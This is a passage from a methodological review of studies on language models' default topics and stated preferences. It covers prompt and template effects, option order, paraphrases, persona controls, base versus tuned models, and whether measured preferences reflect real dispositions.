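This comparison is only approximate. The two models continued the same openings, so if an opening leads both to write about medicine, the effect mostly cancels. Such effects don't cancel between the halves, because each half contains different openings. Each half also has only 18 openings, so its average is less stable than one over all 36. The 0.06 could therefore be a real difference between the models. With 123 categories and 16,000 texts per model, sampling error would produce a divergence of only about 0.003, or perhaps 0.01 with the rarest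 labels included.

Even that depends on the published figures being divergences, as their labels indicate. If the software returned the square root of the divergence, as some programs do, the divergence between the two models would be about 0.004, close to what sampling error alone would give. A better test would check whether the models differ in the same direction in both halves of the openings.

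The style of the opening has a clearer effect. Mathematics and programming are the most common topics after conversational softeners, chain-of-thought phrases and punctuation, while research phrases produce more medicine and biology. This isn't surprising, since "The findings demonstrate" sounds like a scientific paper and "Let's think step by step" sounds like the start of a worked solution, though neither names a topic. If Kwon and Zou had used only research phrases, their models would have looked much more interested in medicine. Any prior calculated from these texts therefore depends on the decision to weight all six styles equally.

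### What the chat template changes

Leaving out the chat template also had large effects. Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models to "Write a metaphor about time", 50 times each, with and without the template. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, while those without it also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

All sixteen models had already been further trained as assistants or reasoners, and deleting the template doesn't undo that training. The repetitive texts show traces of it. More than a quarter of those from GPT-OSS and Qwen contained phrases such as "feel free to" and "let me know". Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), a summary of the research by the company where Kwon works, describes the output as a glimpse of the model's "learned generative prior before alignment and prompting take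 over", and the second half of that description therefore goes too far.

Researchers need a model's base version to see what it writes before instruction training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-trained counterpart, using eight prompts that left the specific topic open and taking 50 completions of each prompt from each model. In every domain, the trained model chose its most common topic more often and covered fewer topics. A study of default topics should therefore state which version it tested, because further training seems to narrow the range considerably.

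### Favourite animals

Some tests ask models for a favourite. In *AI loves octopuses* (2025), Sean Harrington asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek for their favourite animal, 113 times each. Of the 2,486 replies, 37% were octopus, 24% dolphin and 12% dog. Cats got 3% and horses none.

Small changes of wording produced different winners:

| Question | Most common answer |
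|---|---|
| Favourite animal | Octopus, 37% |
| Best animal | Dog, 78% |
| Most likeable animal | Dog, 94% |
| Greatest animal | Whale or blue whale, over 40% |

Harrington then changed "What is the best animal?" to "What animal do you think is the best?", and did the same for the other descriptions. Dogs fell by an average of 14 percentage points, and octopuses rose by an average of 19 points on three of the four questions. These results are hard to reconcile with Harrington's description of the preferences as largely consistent between prompts, although dogs stayed in the top three throughout.

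A reader of the post tested Kimi K2, a Chinese model, by writing the question as a line of dialogue and letting the model supply the answer. The model chose cats 17 times out of 20 when the character answering was called Kimi, and dogs 18 times out of 20 when the character was called Brad. The reader admits that the test was not rigorous, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

The order of questions also affects the answers. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal ten times each, and they chose the octopus in 37 of 40 conversations. In 12 new conversations, Schwitzgebel first asked for their second-favourite animal, and 11 of the answers were octopus. When asked next for their favourite, the models mostly chose crows or ravens. They then denied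 that they would have chosen the octopus if asked for their favourite first, and ChatGPT and Grok put the chance at or near zero.

These models seem to name the octopus whether they are asked for their favorite animal, their second favorite or another they like. A researcher who ordered topics by asking for one rank at a time could get a different result depending on which rank they asked for first.

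### Choices with consequences

A model may name a favourite but not choose it when the choice has an effect. In one informal experiment, six Claude models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, divided ten calls between themselves and GPT-4o. Every call would put the same question to whichever model received it. Each model made the decision 25 times for each of six topics, including quantum mechanics, Buddhism and lucid dreaming. The prompt included the program's code to show that the calls would really take place.

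Claude 3 Sonnet split the calls equally almost every time. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did too, but split them very unequally when the topic was silence or quantum mechanics. Its successor, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, kept most of the calls about Buddhism and self-awareness for itself in every trial. Claude 3 Opus sometimes gave all ten calls to GPT-4o.

The models' explanations make it hard to interpret these splits as interest. Some models kept calls on the grounds that they were well trained on the subject, and others gave calls away to avoid seeming biased. Each topic also had only one question, so a model's choice might reflect the question more than the topic. The question about silence asked what colour it might be if it weren't golden, while the one about bioluminescence asked for biochemical pathways.

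*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* describes a test of three Claude models that took its topics from the models themselves. Tagliabue and Dung first sent three open prompts 100 times each. One invited the model to talk about anything it wanted. The other two asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, one if it could choose anything and the other if it had complete freedom. Claude 3.5 Haiku then picked five keywords from each reply.

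The published lists of the ten most common keywords show how many words each pair of prompts had in common:

| Model | "Talk about anything" and "select anything" | "Talk about anything" and "complete freedom" | "Select anything" and "complete freedom" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The two questions about what the model would like produced similar lists, but the invitation to talk produced a quite different one. Opus 4 wrote about liminal spaces (in-between places such as empty corridors) and bioluminescence when invited to talk, but named consciousness and understanding when asked what it would most like to discuss. Sonnet 3.7's top keyword after the invitation was evolution, which isn't in either of its other lists. The keyword counts may slightly exaggerate the difference, since Opus 4's images from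 nature often suggested consciousness without using the word.

Tagliabue and Dung then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. The letters in one room were about topics the model had mentioned. The other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could enter any room and read any letter. Each condition had ten sessions, and the table gives the average share of letters read in the preferred room.

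| Model | Free choice | Preferred room cost the most | Preferred room paid the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

A model that read letters at random would take 25% from each room. With free choice, Sonnet 4 took more than 25% from the room matching its stated interests in all ten sessions, and Opus 4 did so in nine. Sonnet 3.7 had described its interests as readily as the others but showed no sign of acting on them.

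The conditions with coins are less informative than they look. In one, entering the preferred room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. In the other, models earned 2 coins for entering the preferred room and 20 for entering the room of criticism. But the models had no known use for the coins. They were also charged or paid for entering a room, not for reading, so some walked in and out to collect coins. Sonnet 3.7 finished with an average of 1,150 coins.

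A more basic problem is that, among the alternatives to the preferred letters, only the coding problems offered another topic. The rest were repetitive tasks and insults, and most people would also rather discuss almost anything else. A better test would fill the other rooms with friendly letters about topics such as gardening, football and tax law.

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. They took texts that models had written when free to write anything, and used a language model to compose 20 questions that would lead to similar texts. They mixed these with 180 real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the new questions to all nine kinds of Quora question, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time. They also corrected for a strong tendency in several models to favour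 the option in a certain position.

This is the best evidence so far that what models write freely predicts what they choose to do. Part of the effect may come from style, because the new questions were machine-written and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions. Researchers could measure how much style contributes by testing machine-written questions about subjects that models seldom raise.

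### Why people are missing from these comparisons

Researchers have rarely given people the same tasks as models. The polling company YouGov found that 51% of Britons like or love octopuses, but this figure isn't comparable to the 37% of model replies that name the octopus as a favourite, because people can like any number of animals. YouGov also collected favourites, through interviews by an AI, but published the results as themes and quotations, without the share for each animal. Harrington makes an even looser comparison, with online polls, in which dogs beat cats by much less than they did in the models' replies.

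*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models and people on a more closely matched task. It gave 105 models prompts such as "Name a tree" for 96 categories, repeating each prompt eight times, and compared the answers with norms for how people name category members. In 18 of the 20 categories covered by both the census and the norms, models concentrated on a few answers more than people did. Oak made up 95% of the models' trees, and carrot made up 92% of their vegetables. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

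Naming a carrot shows what someone considers a typical vegetable, but little about their interests. The concentration of answers still matters for topics because it limits the overlap score. If 92% of a model's answers are "carrot" and only 30% of people's are, the overlap coefficient can't exceed 0.38, even if the model's remaining answers match people's perfectly.

The other difficulty is that the spread of answers in a survey comes mainly from differences between people, while the spread in 16,000 texts from Llama 3.2 3B comes from random sampling from a single model. If half a town read only about football and the other half only about gardening, the town would have the same distribution of interests as one person who split their reading equally between the two. Every score described earlier would therefore rate the town and the person as a perfect match.

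Replies pooled from several models are still not independent, because one model can give the same answer many times. In Harrington's data on 22 models' favourite animals, tiger came fourth with 4.8% of replies, almost all of them from Grok 3. Each model supplied 4.5% of the replies, so one model with a fixed answer could put an animal in fourth place. Octopus received 37%. If the 2,486 replies had come from independent people, that figure would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If each model always gave the same answer, there would be only 22 independent replies and the margin would be about 20 points. The true margin lies between these, and models from the same company are probably not independent either.

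Researchers could run a matched study by asking people to continue Kwon and Zou's 36 openings, with each person writing one text, and having the same labeller sort the people's and models' texts. They would need many people. With 123 categories, two samples of 500 people from the same population would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly 0.08 by chance, more than the 0.06 between the two GPT-OSS models. With 5,000 people in each sample, the divergence would fall to about 0.01.

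## Separating a model's prior from the effect of the prompt

Kwon and Zou's 36 openings give a model very little information, but even a lone question mark is a prompt. A language model can only continue a text, so it has a distribution over topics only for a given input. An empty prompt still gives the model some input, because most software inserts a symbol for the start of a text and a chat template adds its own markers.

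A prior is therefore an average over prompts that somebody chose:

$$\pi_w(t)=\sum_{x\in X} w(x)\,P(t\mid x)$$

P(t | x) is the share of topic t in what the model writes after prompt x. The model's prior for topic t, π_w(t), is the weighted average of P(t | x) over a set of prompts X, where each prompt has weight w(x) and the weights add up to 1. The effect of prompt x on topic t is P(t | x) − π_w(t). Both the prior and the prompt effect change if the researcher changes the set of prompts or their weights.

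Suppose one model writes about music in 30% of its texts after a conversational opening and 10% after a research phrase, while a second model does so in 15% and 20%. With equal weight on the two kinds of prompt, the first model writes about music more often (20% versus 17.5%). If three quarters of the prompts are research phrases, the second model does (18.75% versus 15%), and neither weighting is the correct one.

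A prior can also hide differences, as the average did for the town of football readers and gardeners. One model might always write about football after one prompt and always about gardening after another, while a second picks between the two subjects at random every time. Their priors are the same, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two prompts' topics is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second. In general,

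$$H(\pi_w)=\sum_{x} w(x)\,H\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{JSD}_w$$

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is 0 bits when one topic is certain and 1 bit when two topics are equally likely. The first term is the average spread after a single prompt. The second is the divergence among the prompts' distributions, with the same weights. A study that publishes a prior could also publish these two terms without collecting more data.

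### Splitting the variation in one topic's share

Suppose researchers repeatedly ask two models to choose between writing about music and writing about science. They ask either "Which would you rather write about?" or "Which do you find more interesting?", and they list music first half the time. These invented figures are the percentages of replies that choose music.

| Model and wording | Music listed first | Music listed second |
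|---|---|---|
| Model A, "rather" | 63 | 35 |
| Model A, "interesting" | 53 | 29 |
| Model B, "rather" | 41 | 33 |
| Model B, "interesting" | 35 | 31 |

The overall average is 40%. Models A and B average 45% and 35%, each 5 points from the overall average. The two wordings average 43% and 37%, each 3 points away, and the two orders average 48% and 32%, each 8 points away. Because every combination appears once, each factor's contribution to the variance is the square of its distance from the overall average.

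The rest is interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. When music moves to second place, model A's share falls by 26 points and model B's by 6. Each fall differs from the average of 16 by 10 points, or 5 points in each of the model's two cells.

| Source | Points | Squared | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Wording | 3 | 9 | 7% |
| Order | 8 | 64 | 51% |
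| Model with order | 5 | 25 | 20% |
| Model with wording | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Wording with order | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| All three together | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Order accounts for half of the variance, but its main effect shifts both models equally, so it doesn't change which one has the stronger preference for music. The interaction between model and order affects this comparison, because Model A leads by 20 points when music comes first and the models tie when it comes second. A study with one fixed order would report one of these results as the difference between the models.

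*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, makes the same distinction. Relative error covers the components that change the rank order, and absolute error adds those that shift every score together. In the example, the interactions that involve the model total 26, about the same as the 25 for the consistent difference between the models. The tutorial also points out that repeated runs of one prompt show only how reliable that prompt is. A million replies per cell would make all eight percentages very precise, but they would still depend just as much on the wording and order.

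With only 100 replies per cell, each effect in the second table would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 1-point effects would be indistinguishable from noise and the effect of wording would be uncertain.

The split also depends on which versions the researcher compares. Comparing two similar models would shrink the model's share, and comparing two very different wordings would raise the wording's share. This matters for the largest published split of this kind, *The Unsampled Truth*, in which Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models. They used five personas and five versions each of the persona's wording, the instruction, the question's wording and the symbols for the answers, such as 1–5 or A–E. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers further than paraphrasing the persona or the question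 did. Even in the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, these four supposedly irrelevant components explained more of the variation in answers to some questions than the choice of persona did. Personas with more sharply different personalities might have reversed that, as the researchers partly concede. The leading models are also far larger than the ones tested.

### Shuffled options

Shuffling the list of topics separates a model's preference for a topic from the effect of the topic's position. Borah and colleagues apparently didn't shuffle their list. Sixteen topics have about 21 trillion possible orders, so researchers either shuffle at random or rotate the list 16 times, so that each topic appears once in every position. Rotation takes less compute, but nearly every topic keeps the same neighbours, so any effect they have remains.

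Shuffling also doesn't recover the preference a model would show without a position effect. With shuffled options, a model that always picks the first one will appear to have no preference among the 16 topics. In the worked example, model A's figures are consistent with a model that takes the first option automatically 26% of the time and otherwise chooses music 43% of the time, slightly less than the 45% that averaging gives.

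The newest studies disagree about how much the order of the options matters, mainly because the effect depends on the model and the question. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had five models choose between pairs of baby names, numbers and fictional cities, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, while the other four did so 51% to 57% of the time. With cities, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39% of the time. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), order made little difference to most models, but GPT-5 Mini shifted by 16 points towards the first option in one question format and by 23 points towards the last in another. Researchers therefore can't measure a model's position effect on one type of question and subtract it from the results on others.

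The order of the options can change a model's individual answers while barely affecting the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test with 1,402 questions, each asked with its options in three rotations. Using a single fixed rotation would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.2 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining when only the options' positions changed. Similarly, a test of topic preferences could give an accurate overall score but rank several topics wrongly.

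Position seems to affect models' choices more in long lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models chose options nearer the start of the list as the number of options grew, although the right answers were spread evenly. Reversing the numbering did not remove the pattern. Position could therefore matter more in a scheme with 123 categories than in one with six.

### Paraphrases

Rewording a question shows how much the result varies among the wordings tested, but does not show the effect of features they all share. The variation can be small for close paraphrases. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), four large models ranked films under several similar wordings, and the average correlation between a model's own rankings ranged from 0.84 to 0.88.

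Blumer and colleagues tested five models with 50 paraphrases of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" All five models preferred the larger of two numbers, 70% to 79% of the time, but other preferences appeared under some wordings and disappeared under others, usually for no obvious reason. The 50 wordings are also similar to one another, because a language model generated them all from the same question.

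The number of paraphrases limits how precise a silicon sample can be. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, describe a model in which each paraphrase shifts every persona's answers in a similar way. In simplified form, and for a fixed set of personas, the variance of the average answer is

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma_u^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{MN}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{MNR}$$

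M is the number of paraphrases, N the number of personas and R the number of repeats. The three variances in the numerators come from the shift a paraphrase causes in all personas, each persona's own reaction to a paraphrase, and random sampling. More personas reduce only the second and third terms. If the shared shift has a standard deviation of 10 points and there are five paraphrases, the standard error can't fall below 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, however many personas there are.

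Ordinary significance tests ignore the shared shift. Helm and Priebe had personas react to 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers and compared one half of the paraphrases with the other. Both halves expressed the same wish, but in some settings the standard tests reported a significant difference more than 80% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Helm and Priebe propose a test that treats the paraphrase as the unit of analysis. For the same number of calls, using 20 paraphrases with five repeats each detected a real difference between sneakers and boots more often than using five paraphrases with 20 repeats each in nearly every model.

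### Taking the persona out

A persona prompt may match a group's interests only because the model's default already did. To check this, researchers run the same prompt without the persona. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, express the persona's contribution as

$$\Delta s = s(p_g, q_g) - s(p_\varnothing, q_g)$$

Here q_g is the group's own distribution of answers, p_g is the model's distribution when it answers as a member of the group, p_∅ is its distribution with no persona, and s is any similarity score, such as the overlap coefficient for topics. A positive result means the persona made the model's answers more similar to the group's.

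Occhipinti and colleagues applied this to 23 open models that rated how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Without a persona, every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated people, and most models' ratings were closer to those of White people than to those of Black or Asian people. The control therefore has its own leanings, and a persona has less room to improve the match for a group the control already resembles. In models with instruction training, the average effect of personas was close to zero, but this average combined opposite effects. Personas moved the models towards majority groups and away from minority groups, the groups that personas are often meant to represent.

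Removing a persona also makes the prompt shorter, and any change to a prompt can alter the answers. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), some irrelevant additions changed the answers more than demographic details did, but less systematically. A fairer control would replace the persona with an irrelevant passage of about the same length.

Researchers can also add the persona's details step by step. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) did this with 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries, using two small, old models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. These are the median correlations for Qwen.

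| Source of the country averages | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Model given only gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Model given these and the country's name | 0.52 |
| Model given the country's name alone | 0.52 |
| Model given a full profile of 20 details | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries, without a model | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the match came from the country's name. The last row is stronger evidence against silicon samples, because averaging the neighbours' survey results predicted the countries' ranking about as well as the model did and their actual values much more accurately.

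### Swapping the country labels

Scoring a model's lists against the wrong countries, as suggested earlier, shows whether the country labels matter, but the scores are easy to misread. Suppose a model lists topics for Brazil and for Germany, and a researcher scores both lists against the interests of people in both countries, with these invented results.

| | Brazilians | Germans |
|---|---|---|
| List for Brazil | 0.50 | 0.60 |
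| List for Germany | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Germans are easier to match than Brazilians with either list, perhaps because their survey was larger or because their interests are closer to the model's prior. As a result, the list for Brazil fits Brazilians no better than it fits Germans. It is fairer to compare the two lists against the same country's survey. In both countries, people match their own list better than the other country's by 0.10. The correct labels therefore raise the average match to 0.60, from 0.50 with the labels swapped.

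This check needs no new model output, so anyone with the published lists and the human data can run it. It can't show why the label helps because, as Wang points out, a model's answers might reflect what people in a country answer or only what others say about them, and the scores would look the same.

Wang changed or removed the country name in the prompt and left the rest of each respondent's profile as it was. On questions whose scales ran in the usual direction, the median correlation between the model's answers and those of the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong one, so the name clearly affected the answers. But with a wrong name, the answers fitted the named country only 0.012 better than the real one (interval −0.068 to 0.122), perhaps because the other details in the profile still pointed to the real country.

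Other evidence is more favourable to the models. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) changed only the country in profiles from the same survey and compared the resulting shifts with real differences between countries. Across 216 combinations of country and question, the correlation was 0.66. Excluding the smallest shifts, 72% went in the right direction. Labels can evidently carry real information in some systems, so a study of interests has to test whether its own labels do.

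A label can also fail because the model barely changes its answer in response. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries lay close together, near the middle of the scale. Such answers will fit any country near the average, regardless of which country the prompt names.

### Giving people the identical question

The designs so far vary the model's prompt and keep the human data fixed, but wording affects people too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of equivalent prompts, and the average rating moved by 17.7 points on a scale from 1 to 100. The study tested only two pairs of wordings, and one showed no significant effect, so this is weak evidence at most.

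Asking people and models the same question removes differences in wording, but some adaptation is usually necessary. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) replaced the name of the country in each survey question with "your country", and the interviewer's printed card with a written list of answers.

Leaving the labels off a rating scale can reverse a model's answers. Wang's main experiment gave the model most scales as bare numbers, such as 0 to 10, although the human respondents had seen a card with labels. The model ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions, and on ten of these the numbers ran against the direction of the question. Naming the ends of the scale in words largely fixed the problem. In the same way, a study that asked for interest ratings from 1 to 5 without saying which end meant "very interested" could turn a good match into a negative correlation.

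People and models may react differently even to an identical question. Suppose a new wording lowers people's interest in music by 6 points. If it also lowers the model's by 6, the gap between them stays the same. If it raises the model's by 4, the gap changes by 10. Only a study that gives both wordings to both people and models can measure this difference. The order of the options can also affect them differently. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which people favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. A telephone poll and a written prompt with the same fixed list could therefore have opposite biases.

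### How unstable are cultural-alignment scores?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared prompt effects with differences between countries. They gave 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all since replaced. They reversed the direction of the answer options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers varied between real countries with a standard deviation of 0.114, and the formatting changes often moved the models' answers by more than that.

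In a second experiment, the models rated cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results on three dimensions, though not the same three. These results are weaker evidence of instability than those of the first experiment, because a career coach might reasonably judge a letter differently from a hiring manager, while reversing a list of answers shouldn't change anyone's opinion.

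Khan and colleagues also repeated part of a study by Mazeika and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. When offered four answers, none of them neutral, GPT-4o again produced an uneven ranking of 11 countries. When offered a fifth, neutral answer, it chose "no preference" every time. They take this to suggest that such preferences are largely products of the question. That goes a little too far, because a model that has learned to give the safe answer when it is available may still lean one way when it isn't. The result does show that a model's choice when forced doesn't tell us whether it would choose at all, and researchers should expect a survey of topics to give different results if it offers "no preference".

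Finally, they told the models to answer as people from each of 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. An automatically optimised prompt cut this ratio to 1.9. Like Wang's comparison with neighbouring countries, this suggests that a survey from another country can be a better stand-in than a model told to answer as someone from the country being studied.

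### Base models and tuned ones

Comparing a base model with its instruction-trained version holds the original training fixed, so it can show what the later training added. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the trained model chose from fewer topics than the base model when given prompts such as "Think of a food", and it seemed to settle on one before it began writing. When the researchers began its reply with a different topic, its predictions of the words that followed were less certain than when the prompt had asked for that topic. The base model showed the opposite pattern, as if the opening had merely narrowed its options.

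Such a comparison isolates the effect of training only if both versions get the same format, because training and format interact. In the experiment, both versions of Llama 3.1 70B received the same texts as an assistant's turn, as a user's turn and with no chat template. The assistant format made the trained model's next-word predictions considerably more certain but had only a modest effect on the base model's. A study that compared a base model on plain text with a trained one in a chat would combine the effects of training and format.

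Instruction training can also reduce one kind of bias while adding another. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, the average gap between models' match with White people and with Black people was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 after instruction training. But the tendency of personas to help majority groups and harm minority groups appeared only in the trained models.

Which version of a model should count as having the real prior depends on the question. An auditor who wants to know what users will see needs to test the trained model with its chat template. To learn whether a preference for octopuses as a topic came from the pretraining text or from later training, a researcher needs to compare the base model with the trained one.

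### A real disposition, or something all the prompts share?

Some researchers, including Mazeika and colleagues in their work on values, conclude that a pattern that survives many prompts belongs to the model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferences it measured in 23 models stayed coherent through translation into seven languages, changes to phrasing and option labels, and the addition of unrelated text. *Mind the Gap* (2026) put every ordered pair of 16 values into five question templates and says that the stable rankings "reflect genuine model propensities rather than artifacts of generation noise". Its argument for this is weak. The model always picked its most likely word, which makes identical runs agree almost automatically, so the five templates are a better test than repeated runs.

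The opposing view is that stability may come from whatever the prompts have in common. A topic's measured share after prompt x can be written as

$$P(t\mid x)=d+c+e_x$$

where d is the model's disposition, c is the effect of features that every prompt in the set shares, and e_x is whatever is particular to x. Averaging over more prompts from the set shrinks the last term, but it always leaves d + c, and no amount of data from the same set can separate these two.

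Questionnaires provide an example of c. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Agreement with a set of statements and agreement with the opposite statements had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people but +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other as well. A model that agrees with everything will have a perfectly stable profile on any questionnaire whose statements are all worded in the same direction.

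Didenko and colleagues' own benchmark may have a similar problem. They gave 20 models 225 scenarios, each with two defensible actions, and counted how often each model chose the more secular or more emancipated one. They report that the models' ranking stayed the same when the topic, language, sampling temperature or model's role changed, although the scores moved by more than 0.20. But where a word-based check could identify the counted action, that action was the second option 91.5% of the time, and the options were always presented in the same order. A model that favoured second options would therefore look emancipated in both languages and at every temperature.

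The rankings were also less stable across roles than this summary suggests. The average correlation between roles was 0.65 on one scale, where perfectly stable models would have reached about 0.80, and 0.35 on the other, where they would have reached about 0.56. One model, T-Lite, moved from 19th place to 4th.

Trhlik and colleagues tested the argument about shared features by varying the task, which earlier studies had held constant. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture. They chose either with no stated task or while planning a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Switching tasks changed the choices significantly in 37% of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for temperature, the rate expected by chance. The prompt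 with no task also moved all five models towards favouring richer countries, relative to their own averages.

The second experiment gives some support to both views. When the models ranked 50 outcomes, from receiving a dollar to nuclear war, the rankings under different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average. Yet 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks, and among outcomes involving human lives, one model's lowest correlation was 0.42. A list that includes both a dollar and a nuclear war will produce a high overall correlation because the easy comparisons outnumber the hard ones.

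Topic preferences probably behave in much the same way. GPT-OSS wrote about programming and mathematics so much more than the other model families did that a new set of neutral prompts is unlikely to reverse the order. But Llama's shares for psychology and philosophy are nearly equal, so one set of neutral prompts isn't enough to rank them.

A real disposition should also predict what a model does under very different prompts. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that found little sign of this for values. Models' answers to a values questionnaire had a median rank correlation of only 0.04 with the values in their free-text responses to situations. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found stronger evidence for topics, since models chose questions resembling their own free writing even though the two tasks used different prompts.
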